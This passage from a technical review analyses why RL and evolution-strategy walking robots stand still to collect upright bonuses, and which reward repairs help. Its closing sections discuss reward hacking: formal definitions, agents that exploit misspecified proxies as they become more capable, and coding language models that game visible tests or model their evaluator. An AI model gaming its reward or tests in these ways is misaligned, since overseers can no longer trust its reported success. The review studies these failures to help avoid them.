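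That stability reward cannot be a large constant bonus. The hardcore course counts as solved at 300 points within 2,000 steps, and a bonus of 0.15 points a step would let a motionless robot reach that score. A reward for reducing the body's tilt would fit both descriptions better, and it would give nothing to a robot that stood still. The result on this robot may therefore concern a posture reward or the penalty for falling, so it is weak evidence about upright bonuses.

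Even on Hopper and Walker2D, the bonus may not have been the only thing that changed. Milano and Nolfi describe the agents without the bonus as rewarded only for distance, which could mean that the motion costs were missing too. The TD3 experiment by Reda and colleagues varied only the size of the bonus, so it isolates the bonus's effect more clearly, but it covers only one method and one robot.

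The training settings may also have put PPO at a disadvantage without the bonus. According to the Milano and Nolfi preprint, PPO's settings came where possible from a public collection for standard benchmarks, so they presumably suited rewards that included the bonus. PPO might need the bonus less with settings chosen for the progress reward. The networks also differed in size, with 64 internal neurons for OpenAI-ES and two layers of 256 for PPO on Hopper and Walker2D. This makes it harder to say why the two methods differ, though it does not affect comparisons of the same method under different rewards.

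Longer training does not seem to stop OpenAI-ES from standing still. The preprint gives the training length for Hopper and Walker2D as 2^6 steps, presumably a misprint for two million. Pagliuca and colleagues trained the same robots for 50 million steps with the standard rewards, and most of them also stood still.

### Why the methods respond differently

Both studies suggest that the randomness of the policy is an important cause. Pagliuca and colleagues argue that a robot with a random policy has to learn not to fall before it can learn to walk, so it needs a reward for staying up. A nearly deterministic policy can learn to walk directly, but it can also hold a pose, so a large bonus is likely to make it stand still. They offer this as a hypothesis, based on one method of each kind.

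Milano and Nolfi tested the hypothesis on two more methods, and neither result fits it. TD3 learns a deterministic policy, so it should walk without the bonus and stand still with it, as OpenAI-ES does. Instead, it often failed without the bonus and did better with it, as PPO did. SAC learns a stochastic policy, so it should depend on the bonus, but it mostly walked without one. Milano and Nolfi acknowledge that the methods must also differ in how well they explore.

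| | OpenAI-ES | PPO | TD3 | SAC |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Policy | Almost deterministic | Random | Deterministic | Random |
| Main source of variation | Parameters, once per episode | Every action | Every action | Every action |
| What it maximises | Total return | Discounted return | Discounted return | Discounted return, plus a reward for randomness |
| Learns to predict returns | No | Yes | Yes | Yes |
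| Effect of the bonus on Hopper and Walker2D | Harmful | Helpful | Helpful | Small on average |

The table suggests that separating OpenAI-ES from the other three methods fits the results better than grouping the methods by type of policy. OpenAI-ES is the only method that the bonus clearly harmed on these robots. It also differs from the others in where it adds noise, how it counts later rewards, and whether it learns to predict returns. Comparing only these four methods can't show which difference is responsible, because all three differences separate OpenAI-ES from the same three methods.

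Action noise could partly explain why TD3 benefits from the upright bonus. TD3 explores with noisy commands, so it learns from a robot that often loses its balance. If noise were the only reason, SAC should need the bonus at least as much as TD3 does, but it needs it less. Robots trained with action noise can also learn to stand still, as Reda and colleagues' TD3 robots did when the bonus was 5.

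Even in runs without the upright bonus, SAC rewards the policy at every step for keeping its commands random, and a fall ends that reward along with the others. Early in training, when the commands are very random, this could work like a small upright bonus. Milano and Nolfi instead credit the randomness reward with improving SAC's exploration, and their data fit either explanation.

The most direct evidence on action noise is the finding, described earlier, that OpenAI-ES did worse with a random policy like PPO's. If randomness alone kept PPO from standing still, one might expect it to help OpenAI-ES too, but the drop in performance is hard to interpret without knowing how the robots behaved. If the score in this test included a bonus, noise that got a robot to stop holding a pose and stumble forward would have worked as intended but lowered its score. The result does show that OpenAI-ES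 performs badly with large random commands.

Discounting explains well what happens when there is a bonus, because it greatly shortens the walk a robot needs to score as much as it would by standing still. The TD3 Hopper that levelled off at 1,000 points without discounting may be an example.

Discounting may also partly explain why some methods fail without a bonus. Suppose a robot can either dive forward for 20 steps at 3 points a step or walk for a full 1,000-step episode at 1.5. Without discounting, the dive returns 60 points and walking returns 1,500, which is 25 times as much. With a discount factor of 0.99, the returns are about 55 and 150, so walking is worth less than three times as much, and a method is more likely to settle on diving. But discounting cannot explain why SAC usually walked without the bonus while TD3 often failed, unless their discount factors differed a lot.

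**Subtracting the expected return.** PPO subtracts the predicted return, so a bonus included in that prediction has little effect on its update. OpenAI-ES has a version of this protection too, since the bonuses of a mirrored pair cancel when both robots stay up. Milano and Nolfi improved on this in their volleyball game by giving both members of a pair the same serve, so luck with the serve didn't affect the comparison. Walking robots start in nearly the same posture every time, so matching their starts would remove much less luck.

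OpenAI-ES's inability to evaluate single actions is therefore a more convincing explanation than the subtraction itself. It also fits the finding that PPO can learn under action noise that OpenAI-ES cannot handle. But TD3 and SAC also evaluate single actions, and they still differ in how much they depend on the bonus.

The evidence favors a combination of causes. Noise in every action makes balancing harder and an upright bonus more useful, while discounting and assigning credit to individual actions make it easier to move on from standing to walking. OpenAI-ES has none of these features, so it can do without the bonus on some robots but is also more likely to get stuck standing still to collect it. This explanation fits the Hopper and Walker2D results better than one based on policy type, but it is still an interpretation, because the four methods differ in many ways.

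### The experiment that is missing

No published comparison includes the most direct test of the randomness hypothesis, which would train OpenAI-ES on the same robot with small and with large action noise, each with and without the upright bonus, and measure the distance travelled. If randomness is the main cause, OpenAI-ES with large noise should behave like PPO, falling quickly without the bonus and walking with it. If it fails both with and without the bonus, the way PPO assigns credit probably matters more. Milano and Nolfi ran part of this experiment but did not report whether the bonus changed from harmful to helpful as the noise increased.

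The reverse test would reduce PPO's action noise and perturb its parameters instead. Milano and Nolfi mention reinforcement-learning methods that already explore by varying parameters, so the test would not require a new kind of algorithm. If walkers trained this way began to stand still when given the bonus, that would suggest the main cause is where a method adds its noise.

Discounting would be even easier to test. An evolution strategy could discount each reward before summing them over the episode, with no other change to the method. This would show whether standing still becomes less common when distant bonuses count for less, though it would not reproduce PPO's objective exactly, because PPO also updates its policy from states late in the episode. All of these tests should first keep the motion costs fixed and then vary them separately, since the swap by Pagliuca and colleagues changed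 them along with the bonus.

Some newer work varies the reward across both kinds of training. *Benefits of Low-Cost Bio-Inspiration in the Age of Overparametrization* (2026) defines three reward functions for robots and sums each over an episode to get a matching score for evolutionary algorithms. One rewards forward speed alone. Another, adapted from Gymnasium, also penalises large control forces and contact forces. The third encourages movement at 50 centimetres per second with no sideways or vertical speed. A similar study could add an upright bonus and vary it in the same way for every method.

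The lack of such tests also affects how to read benchmark rankings. Pagliuca and colleagues warn that a comparison is biased if its rewards suit only one of the methods. Milano and Nolfi go further and say that benchmarking without adapting the reward to each method "can be useless". That is too strong for users who cannot redesign their reward and need to know which method works best on it. But even when the comparison was limited to PyBullet's standard rewards, OpenAI-ES ranked above PPO on robots that PPO had taught to walk and OpenAI-ES mostly had not. Reporting distance as well as score would have exposed the problem without changing the rewards.

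### When shaping helps an evolution strategy

Evolution strategies do not always do best with the progress reward alone. All three robots in Milano and Nolfi's comparison move in two dimensions and cannot fall sideways. On the two robots in Pagliuca and colleagues' study that can, OpenAI-ES needed several shaping terms, including an upright bonus. For Humanoid that bonus was 0.75, and the robots still learned to walk in most runs. This smaller bonus still discourages falling, but an early gait can earn as much as standing still without lasting as long. With a net progress reward of 1.5 points a step, the break-even point is 333 steps, compared with 571 at the standard bonus of 2.

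Experiments at Keele University provide further evidence that shaping can help. Jackson (2022), in *Neuroevolution of bipedal locomotion*, trained MuJoCo's Humanoid with a copy of OpenAI's evolution strategy. The standard reward, with its upright bonus, produced some fast and efficient walkers, but many robots only shuffled along. Most runs produced robots that stayed up for all 1,000 time steps.

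Jackson then added a stricter rule for ending the episode, which the thesis calls a balance penalty although it subtracts no points. The episode ends if the torso's centre of mass moves outside a circle on the ground, centred on the midpoint between the robot's feet. The circle's radius is a fixed multiple of the distance from the midpoint to either foot.

Jackson tested four multiples, with 20 runs of 600 generations for each. A stricter rule for staying up helped the evolution strategy at 0.75 and 0.5, where the median speed and distance were both more than twice those of the standard runs. These improvements remained statistically significant after correction for multiple comparisons. At 0.25, the rule was so strict that the robots never developed a lasting gait.

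The balance rule makes leaning and stumbling less rewarding, because a robot that leans too far loses the rest of its bonus. A robot that stands still, upright with its feet apart, stays inside the circle and still collects the full bonus. The circle also grows when the feet are farther apart, which may favor a long stride over a shuffle. Jackson did not test this explanation. The resulting gaits were not always natural, and one of the best robots dragged itself forward on one leg while pumping an arm.

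Jackson also tried reducing the motion cost to a quarter of its usual weight from the 500th step onward. The median speed and distance again more than doubled, and one robot walked by putting one leg clearly in front of the other. Jackson and Channon reported these gains as significant in an earlier conference paper on the same experiments, *Neuroevolution of Humanoids that Walk Further and Faster with Robust Gaits*, but they were no longer significant once Jackson corrected for multiple comparisons in the thesis. The evidence for the balance rule is therefore stronger than the evidence for the lower motion cost.

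Combining the two changes made little difference to speed or distance under normal conditions, but it made the gaits much more resistant to action noise. Jackson and Channon tested the finished policies with increasing amounts of random torque. At a standard deviation of 0.4, which is the largest torque that Humanoid's motors normally apply, the robots with both changes had a median speed, distance and time before a fall two to five times those of the other robots. OpenAI-ES performs badly when it trains under heavy action noise, but with suitable shaping it can still find gaits that withstand a good deal of noise.

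## Repairs: removing, delaying or replacing the upright bonus

The simplest repair is to leave the upright bonus out of the training reward, so that even a short stagger forward usually earns more than standing still. This repair has the best record with evolution strategies. But PPO and TD3 often need the bonus, so other repairs are meant to preserve an incentive to stay upright while making standing still less rewarding.

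### Training without the bonus

The table shows the highest average returns that Mania and colleagues reached after removing the bonus from ARS's training reward, across all the settings they tried. The returns shown still include the bonus. The last column is the slowest average speed that could produce each return, assuming the robot collected its full bonus.

| Robot | Best average return | Return for standing still | Slowest possible average speed |
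|---|---|---|---|
| Hopper | 3,909 | about 1,000 | 2.9 m/s |
| Walker2D | 11,389 | about 1,000 | 10.4 m/s |
| Ant | 5,146 | about 1,000 | 4.1 m/s |
| Humanoid | 11,600 | about 5,000 | 5.3 m/s |

None of these robots can have been standing still, and the Walker2D was sprinting. But these are the best results from a large search over settings. With fixed settings and 100 random seeds, ARS succeeded about 70% of the time on every robot except Walker2D, where the rate was only 20%. The failed Walkers may still have been moving. If the threshold was 4,390 points, as in the group's other tests, a Walker2D that stayed up and moved at 3 metres per second would have counted as a failure.

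Some seeds were merely slow, while others led to locally optimal behavior. The one-legged hops and swirling gaits described earlier all appeared in these runs, after the bonus was removed. Removing the bonus doesn't prevent these gaits because the progress reward depends only on how fast the robot moves forward.

Removing the bonus was also not enough by itself for Humanoid. ARS could not train this robot until Mania and colleagues normalised the sensor readings, subtracting each sensor's running average and dividing by its standard deviation. Without this step, a sensor that reads between 90 and 100 affects the torques far more than one that reads between −1 and 1, so the effect of the same random change to a parameter can vary greatly depending on which sensor it applies to.

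Toklu, Liskowski and Srivastava (2020) also report in *ClipUp* that their robots stood still to collect the bonus. They removed the bonus but give no figures for the runs that included it. Their search method, PGPE, resembles the evolution strategies described earlier but also adjusts the noise width for each parameter during training. The ClipUp rule turns PGPE's gradient estimates into steps by rescaling each estimate to a fixed length, adding momentum, and capping the size of the resulting step.

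With the bonus gone, the success of some runs depended on these details. On MuJoCo's Humanoid, all 30 runs with the cap and a step size somewhat above the default passed 6,000 points. Without the cap, 8 of 30 fell short. PGPE also tested more copies per update while episodes were short, up to 3,200 for Humanoid instead of the usual 200. Early in training most copies fall almost at once, so PGPE needs many to find out which parameter changes help.

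To train PyBullet's Humanoid, a harder task, Toklu and colleagues removed the bonus and also cut training episodes from 1,000 steps to 200, reasoning that the hardest part of walking on flat ground is getting started. The median of ten runs reached 3,500 points, the threshold for solving the task, after about 750 million time steps, or 15 hours on a machine with 64 virtual processors. A robot could hardly earn 3,500 points in 200 steps, so they presumably scored the policies over full-length episodes. If so, the robots kept walking well past the 200 steps used in training. A motionless robot would get at most 2,000 points in a full-length episode, even with the bonus restored.

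Shorter episodes could help even if the bonus stayed, because the break-even point for walking is a fixed fraction of the horizon. With this robot's standard bonus of 2 and a net progress reward of 1.5, cutting the horizon from 1,000 steps to 200 lowers the break-even point from 571 steps to 114. Toklu and colleagues removed the bonus and shortened the episodes together, so their result does not show how much each change contributed. Shorter episodes may also produce a gait that lasts 200 steps and then collapses, since a later fall does not affect the training score.

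More recent work also trains Hopper on progress alone. Pagliuca (2026), in *Enhancing Performance of Evolutionary Strategies with Symmetric Sampling (Furthermore, Weight Decay)*, used this reward in PyBullet, and the same reward with a small joint-limit penalty for HalfCheetah. The experiments compared three evolution strategies with variants that added mirrored pairs of copies, weight decay, or both. These are the averages over ten runs:

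| Method | Hopper, original | Hopper, best variant | HalfCheetah, original | HalfCheetah, best variant |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CMA-ES | 1,428 | 1,863 | 325 | 1,319 |
| sNES | 827 | 1,395 | 296 | 1,328 |
| xNES | 1,619 | 1,793 | 351 | 1,561 |

A motionless robot scores about zero on both tasks, so most of these robots were moving. No run included the bonus, so the experiments do not measure the effect of removing it. They do show that a search can get stuck without the bonus. On HalfCheetah, all three original methods ended at around 300 points, and adding mirrored pairs alone raised the averages roughly fourfold. On Hopper, the gains from mirrored pairs were not statistically significant, and a simple hill climber averaged only 302.

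Removing the bonus has also failed. Without it, the PyBullet Ants stood still and the PPO Hoppers and Walkers soon fell. The starting policy may affect whether removal works. ARS starts with every parameter at zero, so its first policy applies no torque and receives no motion penalty. Toklu and colleagues also started their search near zero. PPO starts with large random commands, which are penalized immediately. On Gymnasium's Ant, this penalty can cancel the whole bonus, so without the bonus every extra step would lower the return until the robot learned to move forward.

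### Delaying the bonus

*EvoTorch* describes a bonus for Humanoid that is zero for the first 400 steps of each episode, then rises steadily to 10 points per step at step 700 and stays there until the end. It is meant to matter only later in training, when the robots have learned to walk and their episodes last longer.

A robot that falls before step 400 collects no bonus. If it falls at a step T between 400 and 700, it collects about (T − 400)²/60 points, which comes to 1,500 at step 700. The last 300 steps add another 3,000. Standing still for the whole episode earns 4,500 points, only 10% less than under the usual constant bonus of 5 per step.

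The table compares the two kinds of bonus with no bonus, again assuming that a walking robot earns a net 1.5 points of progress per step.

| Behavior | Constant bonus of 5 | Delayed bonus | No bonus |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stands for 300 steps, then falls | 1,500 | 0 | 0 |
| Stands for all 1,000 steps | 5,000 | 4,500 | 0 |
| Walks for 100 steps, then falls | 650 | 150 | 150 |
| Walks for 300 steps, then falls | 1,950 | 450 | 450 |
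| Walks for 700 steps, then falls | 4,550 | 2,550 | 1,050 |
| Walks for all 1,000 steps | 6,500 | 6,000 | 1,500 |

With the delay, a complete stand scores almost as much as before and still beats most imperfect walks. The break-even point worsens, from 769 steps to about 870, because so much of the bonus now comes at the end. The delay helps among robots that fall early. Under the constant bonus, a robot that stands for 300 steps scores more than twice as much as one that walks for 100, but with the delay, the walker scores more. A search also no longer gets rising rewards for learning to stand for 50 steps, then 100, then 300, on the way to a complete stand.

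The repair therefore works only if the search finds a gait before it finds a pose the walker can hold. Ranking probably helped in EvoTorch's runs because it stopped the rare copy that stood for the whole episode from dominating the update.

EvoTorch tested the schedule with PGPE and ClipUp in Brax, a simulator that runs on graphics processors. The median of 30 runs passed 6,000 points in under six minutes, and scores reached around 10,000 after 100 generations. A motionless robot could not reach either score under the delayed or the constant bonus. The test shows that an evolution strategy can learn to walk under the schedule, but it doesn't show that the delay caused the success, because there were no runs with a constant bonus or without a bonus.

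A smaller final bonus would address the part of the problem that the delay does not. If the bonus rose to 1 point a step instead of 10, standing for the whole episode would earn 450 points, the same as walking for 300 steps and falling.

The schedule looks like a poor fit for policy gradients. With a discount factor of 0.99, the whole delayed bonus is worth about 6 points at the start of an episode, compared with 500 for a constant bonus of 5, so an untrained robot would learn almost as if the bonus had been removed. The robots' observations also don't include the time step, so the value network could not distinguish a posture at step 100, where it earns nothing, from the same posture at step 800, where it earns 10 points.

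### Rewarding changes in posture

Unlike the upright bonus, potential-based shaping rewards a robot for improving its posture rather than for holding it. Jeon and colleagues tested it on a simulation of MIT's humanoid robot, which they trained with PPO to run at commanded speeds. They compared three rewards over ten runs each. The first was their basic reward. The second added direct rewards for a level torso, a torso height of 60 centimetres, and symmetrical legs. The third turned those terms into potentials.

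The direct rewards gave a robot in the preferred posture up to 11 points a step, compared with up to 10 for matching the commanded speed and 5 for matching the commanded turn. The torso term works much like an upright bonus that shrinks gradually as the robot tilts. PPO still learned to run, probably because a running robot could also collect most of the posture reward.

Potentials made little difference to learning speed. The robots trained with them reached a slightly higher score on the basic reward, slightly sooner, and the ten runs varied about half as much as with the other two rewards. The larger benefit was that training became less sensitive to the weights of the posture terms. When Jeon and colleagues varied each weight from a tenth of its tuned value to ten times it, potential-based training hardly changed. When the terms were added directly to the reward, large weights made the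 robots concentrate on posture and follow their commands less well. Rewarding a level torso was especially harmful, since a running body has to lean and sway.

Even at the tuned weights, the direct height reward held the torso at an average of 59.6 centimetres, almost exactly the target. With the potential, the torso settled at 63.9 centimetres. The potential guided the robot toward an upright posture early on without fixing its exact running height.

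Jeon and colleagues had to modify the theory to get stable training. They left the discount factor out of the shaping term, which gives up the guarantee that the best policy stays the same. The size of the change is easy to work out:

Φ(s′) − Φ(s) = [ γ·Φ(s′) − Φ(s) ] + (1 − γ)·Φ(s′)

The part in brackets is the correct shaping reward. The rest is a direct reward equal to 1% of the potential at each step when γ is 0.99. For an upright potential of 1, this adds a hidden upright bonus of 0.01 points a step, which is too small to matter beside 10 points for speed.

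These results do not show that potentials can replace an upright bonus altogether, because the basic reward's penalty for falling already gave PPO a strong incentive to keep the walker upright. They also provide little evidence about evolution strategies, for which nearly all of the shaping cancels.

Many recent reward functions replace the open-ended progress reward with one for matching a target speed. *Beyond Reward Hacking* (Bora, 2026) analyses a common version, exp(−(speed error)²/σ²), with σ set to 0.5. A motionless robot gets 2% of the maximum reward when the target is 1 metre per second, but 70% when the target is 0.3. Slow commands can therefore bring back much of the incentive to stand still, even with no upright bonus in the formula.

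### Changing the costs, the starting poses or the search

One repair that leaves the bonus unchanged is to phase in the motion penalties, as the ANYmal researchers did. By the time the penalties reach full strength, the robot should have a gait efficient enough to score higher than standing still. This cannot help if standing still is the best policy under the final weights, because more training would then lead back to it.

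Varying the starting pose makes holding a frozen pose less reliable. A fixed set of joint angles may hold up a robot that starts upright and at rest, but one that starts tilted or in mid-stride may have to step to avoid falling. Reda and colleagues varied starting poses to keep a Walker2D policy trained with TD3 from settling into a standing posture when the policy commanded joint angles. They did not test this as a remedy for an oversized bonus.

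Another option is to reward new behavior. Conti and colleagues recorded each Humanoid's final position in an archive. A policy's novelty was the average distance from its final position to the nearest ones in the archive. Their simplest method replaced the return with novelty in the evolution strategy's update. A second method gave novelty and return equal weight. A third started with return alone and shifted weight to novelty whenever progress stalled.

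Rewarding robots for ending in new places should work well against standing still. A motionless robot always ends near its starting point, so once the archive holds a few such episodes, standing still receives almost no novelty reward. A robot that stumbles forward and falls receives more because it ends somewhere new.

However, Conti and colleagues tested a different trap. They put a three-sided enclosure in front of a Humanoid and rewarded it only for distance travelled forward, with no upright bonus. The ordinary evolution strategy got stuck in the enclosure in all ten runs. The novelty methods found ways around it, and the adaptive one scored highest. Without the enclosure, novelty slowed the search, and both the novelty-only method and the equal mixture scored lower than the ordinary strategy. The adaptive method did about as well as the ordinary strategy.

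In the test without the enclosure, Conti and colleagues changed Humanoid's speed term to a distance term that let the robot walk in any direction, and they apparently kept its upright bonus. The ordinary evolution strategy still learned to walk, and they concluded that the task did not seem deceptive for it. This is only weak evidence that standing still is uncommon, because the new term may have been large enough to outweigh the bonus.

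The Atari game Seaquest provided a closer parallel to standing still. The ordinary strategy sent its submarine to the bottom to shoot fish and never came up for air, because surfacing meant giving up points for a while. Its median score stayed at 960, while the equal mixture reached 2,330. The adaptive method also got stuck at 960, because it changed its weights by only 0.05 every 50 generations. In a run of 200 generations, the weight on return could fall only from 1 to about 0.8. Changing the weights every 10 generations solved the problem.

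### Automated reward design and better checks

Language models can now write and revise reward functions. In a typical system, the model writes several rewards as code, a learner trains on each one, and the model uses the results to write better versions. This approach suits the problem of standing still especially well because each reward is evaluated by how a particular learner behaves after training on it. Such a system could find that OpenAI-ES needs a smaller upright bonus than PPO, but this remains untested because the published systems mostly train with policy-gradient methods.

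A system may select rewards by a misleading score. If it ranked candidates by the standard Humanoid return, it would choose a reward that produced a motionless robot with 5,000 points over one that produced a walker with 4,000. *A Bird's-Eye View of Iterative Reward Design* (2026) found a related weakness in HumanoidBench, a set of simulated humanoid tasks. Of 67 learned policies, 9 earned at least 75% of the benchmark's reward for walking or crawling, and human raters judged all 9 unnatural. Hand-written policies earned similar scores by hopping while facing backwards or rocking in place.

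Some systems instead use an image-interpreting model to judge the robot's behavior. That might catch a robot that never moves, but it is less reliable for poor gaits. In the same study, human ratings of whether a robot had completed its task correlated only weakly with the benchmark score on HumanoidBench (0.26), compared with 0.78 on a set of robot-arm tasks. Forward speed is hard to judge from video when a robot is flailing. These figures are rough because the study had only two raters, both authors.

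Checking each part of the reward separately is more promising. A sample report from *RDA* (2026), another automated system, covers a humanoid that stands up and then has to move to a package. The report shows that the robot's speed reward stayed high while its posture reward dropped, and it identifies the movement as a crouched crawl. The same check would expose a motionless robot, because its posture reward would be high and its speed reward near zero, a difference hidden when only the total reward is reported.

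Bora describes a humanoid trained with PPO to lift one leg by following a reference motion, but it kept both feet on the ground. The reference motion was impossible because it put the robot's centre of mass 21 centimetres to the side of the supporting foot, so no change to the reward could have fixed the problem. Requiring the robot not to fall did not help, because it already met that requirement by standing on both feet. Bora tried seven changes to the reward, the starting conditions and the exploration, and none worked. After Bora corrected the motion and fed it directly to the joints, the foot stayed off the ground for the whole movement.

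The training statistics had also misleadingly put the foot's height at 61% to 69% of the target. When Bora turned off the action noise, the policy never lifted the foot; the noise alone had been tipping it onto its toe. Anyone testing a repair on a policy-gradient method should therefore measure movement with the noise off, or random jitter may look like the start of a step.

### Which repairs suit which method

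| Repair | Evolution strategies | Policy gradients and related methods |
|---|---|---|
| Remove the bonus | Strong results on several robots | PPO and TD3 often fail; SAC mostly manages |
| Use a smaller bonus | Worked on PyBullet's Ant and Humanoid | TD3 did better with 1 than with 0 or 5 |
| Delay it within the episode | Robots learned to walk; no comparison runs | Untested, and a poor fit in theory |
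| Use potentials | Almost no effect in theory | Easier tuning, little gain in speed |
| Phase in motion costs | Untested in this form | Used successfully with TRPO |
| Vary starting poses | Untested as a repair | Used with TD3 and joint-angle commands |
| Reward new behavior | Escaped a walled trap | Untested as a repair |

Removing the bonus is the sensible first choice for an evolution strategy. It is easy, and two groups whose robots stood still got good walkers after doing it. If the robots then fall too often, a small bonus can reward longer episodes without making standing still competitive with walking. Novelty search is more demanding and makes most sense when removing the bonus has failed.

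For PPO and TD3, it is usually better to keep the bonus and adjust its size. Potential-based shaping is another option for both. If a robot stands still under a moderate bonus, the motion penalties are a likely cause and worth reducing first.

The two groups may also need the bonus at different times. PPO needs it most at the start, while an evolution strategy could do without it until it has a gait, then use it to stabilize the gait. In the one-parameter example, a search that had already found a walking gait kept it when the reward included a bonus of 1. This suggests adding the bonus gradually over training for an evolution strategy and perhaps phasing it out for PPO. However, PPO's gaits on HalfCheetah and Ant deteriorated under rewards with little or no bonus, so it may be safer to keep some of it.

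## Reward hacking or failed search: what kind of proxy failure this is

Two different faults can leave a Humanoid standing still and earning 5,000 points. Both look like reward hacking, in which a learner collects a high reward without doing what its designer wanted. The reward function may be wrong, so that the policy with the highest return is one the designer doesn't want, and better optimisation makes the behavior worse. Or the highest return may come from a good gait that the search never reaches, in which case better optimisation helps.

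The remedy depends on whether the reward is wrong or the search failed. *Consequentialist Objectives and Catastrophe* (2026) lists several works that discuss limiting optimisation power to reduce the risk from misspecified objectives. That could help when the reward is wrong, but it would not help a walker that stands still because its search stopped too early.

### A definition and three policies

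Skalse, Howe and colleagues (2022), in *Defining and Characterizing Reward Hacking*, gave the first formal definition. Let J_true(π) be the expected return of a policy π under the true reward, and J_proxy(π) its expected return under the proxy. The two rewards are hackable, relative to a given set of policies, if the set contains policies π and π′ such that

J_true(π) > J_true(π′) and J_proxy(π) < J_proxy(π′)

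Switching from π to π′ then raises the proxy return and lowers the true one. Their example is a robot that cleans an attic, a bedroom and a kitchen, all equally valuable. If the proxy rewards cleaning the attic and the bedroom, no switch can raise the proxy return while leaving fewer rooms clean. If it rewards cleaning only the attic, the rewards are hackable, because cleaning the attic alone earns a higher proxy return than cleaning the other two rooms.

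For a walker, suppose the true reward is progress alone. With Walker2D's bonus of 1 and a net progress reward of 1.5 per step, three typical policies compare as follows:

| Policy | Steps completed | Distance | True return | Proxy return |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Standing | 1,000 | 0 m | 0 | 1,000 |
| Stumbling | 100 | 1.2 m | 150 | 250 |
| Walking | 1,000 | 12 m | 1,500 | 2,500 |

A search that moves from stumbling to standing raises the proxy return but lowers the true return, so the rewards meet the definition of hackable over these three policies. But walking has the highest return under both rewards, so a search that ends at standing has also failed to find the proxy's best policy.

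Under Skalse and colleagues' definition, standing still can be both reward hacking and a failed search. They use "optimising" to mean running a search that tends toward higher proxy returns, whether or not it finds an optimum, and they note that some well-known examples of reward hacking are not optimal under the proxy.

This definition is easy to meet. Skalse and colleagues proved that, over the set of all stochastic policies, two rewards are unhackable only if one of them is constant or both rank every policy the same way. Almost any shaping term that changes the ranking makes a reward hackable. Knowing that an upright bonus makes a reward hackable therefore helps little in judging how much harm the bonus does.

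The result for the three walkers also depends on how bad the designer considers a fall. If it is worse than losing 150 points of progress, standing is better than stumbling, and the two rewards rank all three policies in the same order. This is a reasonable view of Humanoid, whose stated goal includes not falling over.

Laidlaw and colleagues (2024) instead judge a proxy only by its best policy. As *Repairing Reward Functions with Feedback to Mitigate Reward Hacking* (2025) states their definition, a proxy that correlates with the true reward is hackable if its best policy earns a lower true return than some reference policy. If the reference policy stands or stumbles, the walker's proxy is not hackable, because its best policy walks. The proxy could be hackable relative to a very fast gait that falls before the episode ends, because the bonus can favor a gait that is slower and steadier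 but still walking.

### When standing would be the best policy

In PyBullet, the motionless robots trained with OpenAI-ES outscored the walkers trained with PPO. But much better policies existed under the simulator's standard rewards, and OpenAI-ES mostly missed them. Reda and colleagues trained TD3 on PyBullet's default tasks and reached average returns of 2,300 on Hopper, 2,459 on Walker2D, 2,808 on HalfCheetah and 3,422 on Ant. A motionless robot gets at most about 1,000 on each.

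As the earlier arithmetic showed, no bonus can make standing optimal if some gait makes net progress and never falls. A large enough bonus can do so if every available gait sometimes falls. Let E be the expected number of steps a walker completes, H the horizon, and v its net progress reward per step. Standing has the higher total return when the bonus b satisfies

b > v·E / (H − E)

The table gives the smallest such bonus for a net progress reward of 1.5 and a horizon of 1,000, assuming that a standing robot never falls. The last column uses a discount factor of 0.99 and ignores the time limit.

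| The steadiest gait falls on average once in | Bonus above which standing wins, total return | Bonus above which standing wins, discounted return |
|---|---|---|
| 200 steps | 0.4 | 3 |
| 1,000 steps | 2.6 | 15 |
| 5,000 steps | 14.5 | 76 |

If the method maximised the total return, Humanoid's bonus of 5 would therefore make standing optimal for a robot that fell once in 1,000 steps even when walking as well as it could. A better search would then find the standing policy more reliably.

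Penalties on movement can also make standing optimal, but the standard weights on Gymnasium's Humanoid are far too low for that. The best policies trained with ARS ran at 5.2 metres per second or more, which gives at least 6.5 points of forward reward per timestep. Even if such a gait used the maximum torque at every joint, the weight on squared torques would have to rise from 0.1 to about 2.4 for standing to score equally.

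An evolution strategy complicates this analysis because it maximises the smoothed return, which is the average return over many perturbed copies of a policy. In the earlier example, where small parameter changes break the gait, wide noise gave walking a smoothed return of about 640, compared with 1,000 for standing. A perfect optimiser of the smoothed return would therefore choose standing, even though walking scores higher on the reward function itself. Training for longer would not change this, but narrower noise might if the search began near a gait.

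### Whether more capable learners exploit rewards more

Pan, Bhatia and Steinhardt (2022), in *The Effects of Reward Misspecification*, tested how reward hacking changes as learners become more capable. They wrote nine faulty proxies for four simulated tasks: controlling traffic, responding to an epidemic, dosing insulin and playing the Atari game Riverraid. They trained agents on each proxy and measured the true reward. In their main test, they increased the number of network parameters by a factor of 100 to 10,000, depending on the task. As the networks grew, the true reward fell under five of the nine proxies. In four of those cases, it fell suddenly at a certain network size, as the agents switched to a different strategy.

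In one of these cases, the agent learned to stop moving. It controlled a car merging onto a highway, and the proxy rewarded the average speed of all the cars. Small networks merged and slowed the traffic slightly. Larger ones stopped the car before it merged, which kept the highway traffic moving fast but left the car's passengers stuck. Stopping had the higher proxy return, so the more capable agents were better at finding it. Under the standard weights, a walker gets a lower return from standing than from walking, so a sufficiently capable learner should abandon standing.

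The task most like an upright bonus was a version of Riverraid that rewarded the agent for keeping its plane alive while shooting as little as possible. Larger networks generally flew better, survived longer and earned more game points, the true reward. But some agents collected the survival reward by exploiting a bug that halted the plane at the start of the level while the game continued.

Pan and colleagues also sorted the proxies by type of error. In a "misweighting", the proxy measures the right things but gives them the wrong relative importance. The upright bonus fits this description if the designer wants a robot that walks without falling. Only one of the four misweightings led to a drop in true reward, compared with four of the five proxies that measured the wrong quantity or covered too narrow an area. Nine proxies are too few to establish a rule, and none of the agents were trained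 with an evolution strategy.

Fixing a failed search can also expose a fault in the reward. Skalse and colleagues cite a 2021 experiment in which a HalfCheetah learned to cartwheel and scored so far above earlier results that it broke the simulator. A learner that gets past standing still may not stop at the gait its designer intended.

Sometimes the intended behavior and the failure earn about the same reward. *Traversing the solution space of neural networks with Hessian Null Space Continuation* (2026) started with a policy that steered a boat around a small grid racetrack as intended, then changed the network's parameters in directions that should leave the return almost unchanged. Some resulting policies stepped on and off a single reward tile and made no progress around the track. Better optimisation would not reliably remove this failure, because the good and bad policies had similar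 returns.

Recent results are mixed on whether stronger code-writing language models are more prone to reward hacking. *SpecBench* (2026) compared coding agents' scores on tests they could use during the task with their scores on held-out tests. Nearly all the agents did well on the first set. The gap between the two scores was smaller for stronger models, but even the strongest had one. By contrast, *Proxy Reward Internalization and Mechanistic Exploitation* (2026) found that visible reward hacking appeared in its coding environment only above a certain model scale. Probing showed that the models that hacked could also model the evaluator.

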